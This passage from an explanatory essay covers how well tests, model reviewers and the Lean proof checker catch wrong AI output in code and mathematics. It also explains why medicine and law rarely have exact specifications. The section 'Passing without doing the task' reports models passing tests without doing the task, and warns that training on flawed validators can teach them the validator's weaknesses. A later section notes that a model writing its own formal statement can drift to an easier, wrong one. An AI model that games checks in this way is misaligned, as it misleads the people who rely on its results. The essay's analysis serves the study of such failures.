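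They illustrate this with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on a set of short programming exercises. In 58% of the exercises it writes correct code 87% of the time, and in the other 42% it does so 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. Those values imply the following:

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Share of exercises | Share of these programs that are right |
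|---|---|---|
| First | 66.9% | 83.5% |
| Second | 14.6% | 58.0% |
| Third | 6.7% | 41.8% |
| Any, with no limit on attempts | 100% | 71.6% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, because most programs that first pass on the third attempt are wrong. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the model should stop after one. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, the model shouldn't try at all. These limits apply even if computing costs nothing. In experiments with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good.

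They also found that some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, so a weak model with a good set of tests can't always replace a stronger one.

The opening example raised the possibility that $f$ rises as models improve. Iyengar measured this for 17 models on the same exercises. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rate rose with accuracy almost without exception.

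This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances, because they counted wrong programs as a share of accepted ones. Suppose Vicuna-7B gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and GPT-4o gets 900. At those rates, about 14 of Vicuna-7B's 900 wrong programs pass, along with 31 of GPT-4o's 100. Wrong programs then make up 12% of what passes from Vicuna-7B and 3% from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are more trustworthy, but much less of that is due to the tests, which multiply the odds of a right program by about 3 for GPT-4o and about 67 for Vicuna-7B.

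This is fairly strong evidence that a team needs to remeasure its validator whenever it changes the model, though the result may not apply to every kind of validator. Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each model removed the effect for validators that give a score, but tests that return only pass or fail have no pass mark to reset.

Retrying helps with false rejections, because a correct answer gets another chance. Without retries, a strict validator can do more harm than good. On a set of real software problems, an agent fixed 32.5% when the program submitted the agent's only attempt unchecked, but 25.1% when a model-based checker could block that attempt.

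### What tests leave out

One exercise in that set is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also dropped the decimal part of each number, so 5.5 became 5. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Each test checks one example of correct behaviour, so the specification is only as complete as the list of examples.

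Larger projects have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs reported in public software projects, each with tests to check the fix. Other researchers wrote stronger tests for it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that the stronger tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the original tests.

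A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some failed to fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

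Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be quite different today, though the tests still can't detect clumsy code that works.

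Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, and others accept incomplete repairs. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. A company that used such tests to decide which patches to accept would reject some correct patches and accept some faulty ones.

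In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tried to write down more of what maintainers want. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, setting limits on which files a patch may change and what style it should follow. Each task's author also acted as a lazy programmer and tried to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote an unusual but valid one to see whether the checks would reject it. A hospital or insurer could cheaply copy these two exercises to find false acceptances and false rejections before involving any model.

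In one of their tasks, such a specification covers a fault that no test of current behaviour could find. The task asks the model to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text either way today, but the maintainer rejects the patch because the lines would separate if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The maintainer had to foresee this fault and write it down, and other maintainers might not agree that it justifies a rejection.

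### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes pass the tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training could make this worse, because a model that learns from an imperfect validator may learn the validator's weaknesses instead of the task.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents made to speed up software and that maintainers accepted. It measured how often these changes fell short, not how often models exploit tests. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower, and nearly half changed its behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. In most cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. FrontierCode checks for this by running the agent's new tests on the unrepaired program, where they must fail.

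Many teams now have a second model review each patch. Shen and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at three levels of effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests. They reviewed 90 patches that had passed the original tests, but 55 of these patches were wrong. Opus at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. At low effort, it accepted 67%.

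Over all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches and 288 of 315 correct ones, so $f$ is about 59% and $r$ is about 91%. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by only about 1.6. If a sixth of the incoming patches were wrong, as in the project that supplied the 90 patches, the share of correct patches would rise from 83% before review to about 89% among those accepted. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average, so even this modest gain may be worth paying for.

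The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, fixing the reported fault may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Shen and colleagues had already corrected 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews, 8 of them because a test was too strict or broken. People had to judge repeatedly what counted as a correct repair, even though every patch came with two sets of tests and an official solution.

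### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can rule out false acceptance almost completely. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a short list of axioms. An author can leave a gap to fill later, but Lean reports it.

As long as the kernel has no bug, $f$ is zero for the statement as written in Lean, so precision is 100% for any model that ever finds a proof. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is as safe to use as one that succeeds every time, only slower. Retrying takes only time and computing power, so the limit that Stroebl and colleagues found doesn't apply. They also make this exception for proof checkers.

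On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both computed by multiplying one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combining the products from all possible choices. They differ only in the signs given to those products. Even so, there is a fast method for computing the determinant, while the work in the best known method for the permanent roughly doubles with each additional row.

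The two proofs show that no fast method for the permanent exists, if "method" means a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds for a table with $n$ rows. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

$$\exp\left(c\,(\log n)^{4/3}\right)$$

for some constant $c > 0$ and large $n$, and OpenAI's has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. A polynomial such as $n^k$ equals $\exp(k \log n)$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so the work grows faster than every polynomial. The result doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

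*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and that its Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. A Chinese news report, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), puts OpenAI's Lean version at about 440,000 lines. Nobody has to read those lines to know that the steps are valid, because Lean checks them. Testing a tax program of the same length with sample returns doesn't give a company that assurance, because the returns reach only some of the branches.

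### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether the formal statement says what people intended. As 新智元 points out, someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, with no missing conditions or altered definitions.

A statement about the permanent can be false because it leaves out one condition. In number systems where $1 + 1 = 0$, subtracting a number is the same as adding it, so $ad - bc$ equals $ad + bc$ and the permanent is the determinant, which has a fast method. This makes the statement "the permanent has no fast method in any number system" false. Aaronson gives the bounds only for systems where $1 + 1$ isn't zero, and a proof that VP ≠ VNP in the remaining systems has to use a different formula. A reader of the Lean version would need to check for this kind of condition.

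Checking a theorem's translation into Lean takes much less reading than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an AI release that lists its twelve main statements, where to find each one and which axioms it uses. To check the translation, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions they use, since a theorem about "circuits" could rest on an unusual definition of a circuit.

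One project in Reservoir, a public index of Lean packages, contains a theorem whose name suggests a major step towards proving P ≠ NP. Lean accepts the theorem, but the developers warn that it depends on assumptions that contradict each other. Any statement can be proved from such assumptions, so the theorem is no evidence about whether P ≠ NP. The developers state that the project doesn't prove P ≠ NP, but a reader who saw only the theorem's name and Lean's approval could easily think that it did.

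A less obvious mismatch occurred with problem 124 on a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025, an AI system produced a valid Lean proof of an easier version of the problem, which lacked a condition that Erdős had left out of some of his descriptions. The harder version stayed open. The omission was Erdős's, so a perfect translation of the listed wording into Lean would have preserved it.

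Public announcements can also suggest more than was proved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The published result is narrower than the announcement suggested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. It shows that a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must involve some outside influence. A reader who assumed there was none would misunderstand what Lean had checked, even though the proof is sound.

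Retrying can make such mismatches more likely if the model also writes the formal statement. If it drafts ten versions of a theorem and keeps the first one it can prove, a version that accidentally omits a difficulty is more likely to be kept because it is easier to prove. The model could then end up with a valid proof of the wrong statement. Having a person approve the statement before the search begins, and leaving it unchanged afterwards, removes this problem.

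Formal proofs no longer require years of specialist work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI needed only 17 more hours with GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes argument. As formalisation takes less work, reading the statement being proved becomes a larger part of what people still have to do.

### Why medicine and law seldom have such a specification

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that people can't write sound validators for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which experts use but can't fully put into words. He adds that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic, since no exact check can prove it wrong.

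A mathematical definition can't be wrong about the thing it defines, because it creates that thing. The permanent of a matrix, for example, is whatever its definition makes it. Medicine deals with things like pneumonia, which existed before anyone defined them. A treatment guideline describes what has worked for past patients, and it can be wrong about the next one because of an unrecorded condition or an undiscovered drug interaction.

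Medicine also lacks the feedback that makes retrying so effective in mathematics. A model can make small changes to a failed proof and resubmit it to Lean thousands of times without harming anyone. A doctor usually has one chance to treat an illness, and the result is ambiguous because some patients recover despite the wrong drug and others get worse on the right one.

Law is closer to mathematics, because legislators create things by defining them. A person is a British citizen if the Act makes them one. But legislators often choose open terms such as "good character" so that an official or a judge can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Replacing the term with a complete list of conditions would change the law. Judges can also revise what a term means after the rules are in use, whereas the definition of a permanent stays the same.

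A legislature could close this gap for a narrow subject. For example, it could publish a tax form as a program and declare that the program, not the English instructions, is the law. A solver could then prove that a tax bill is legally correct. But if the program contained the mistake that denied older couples a Virginia tax exemption, the couples would presumably go to court and argue that the legislature had meant something else.
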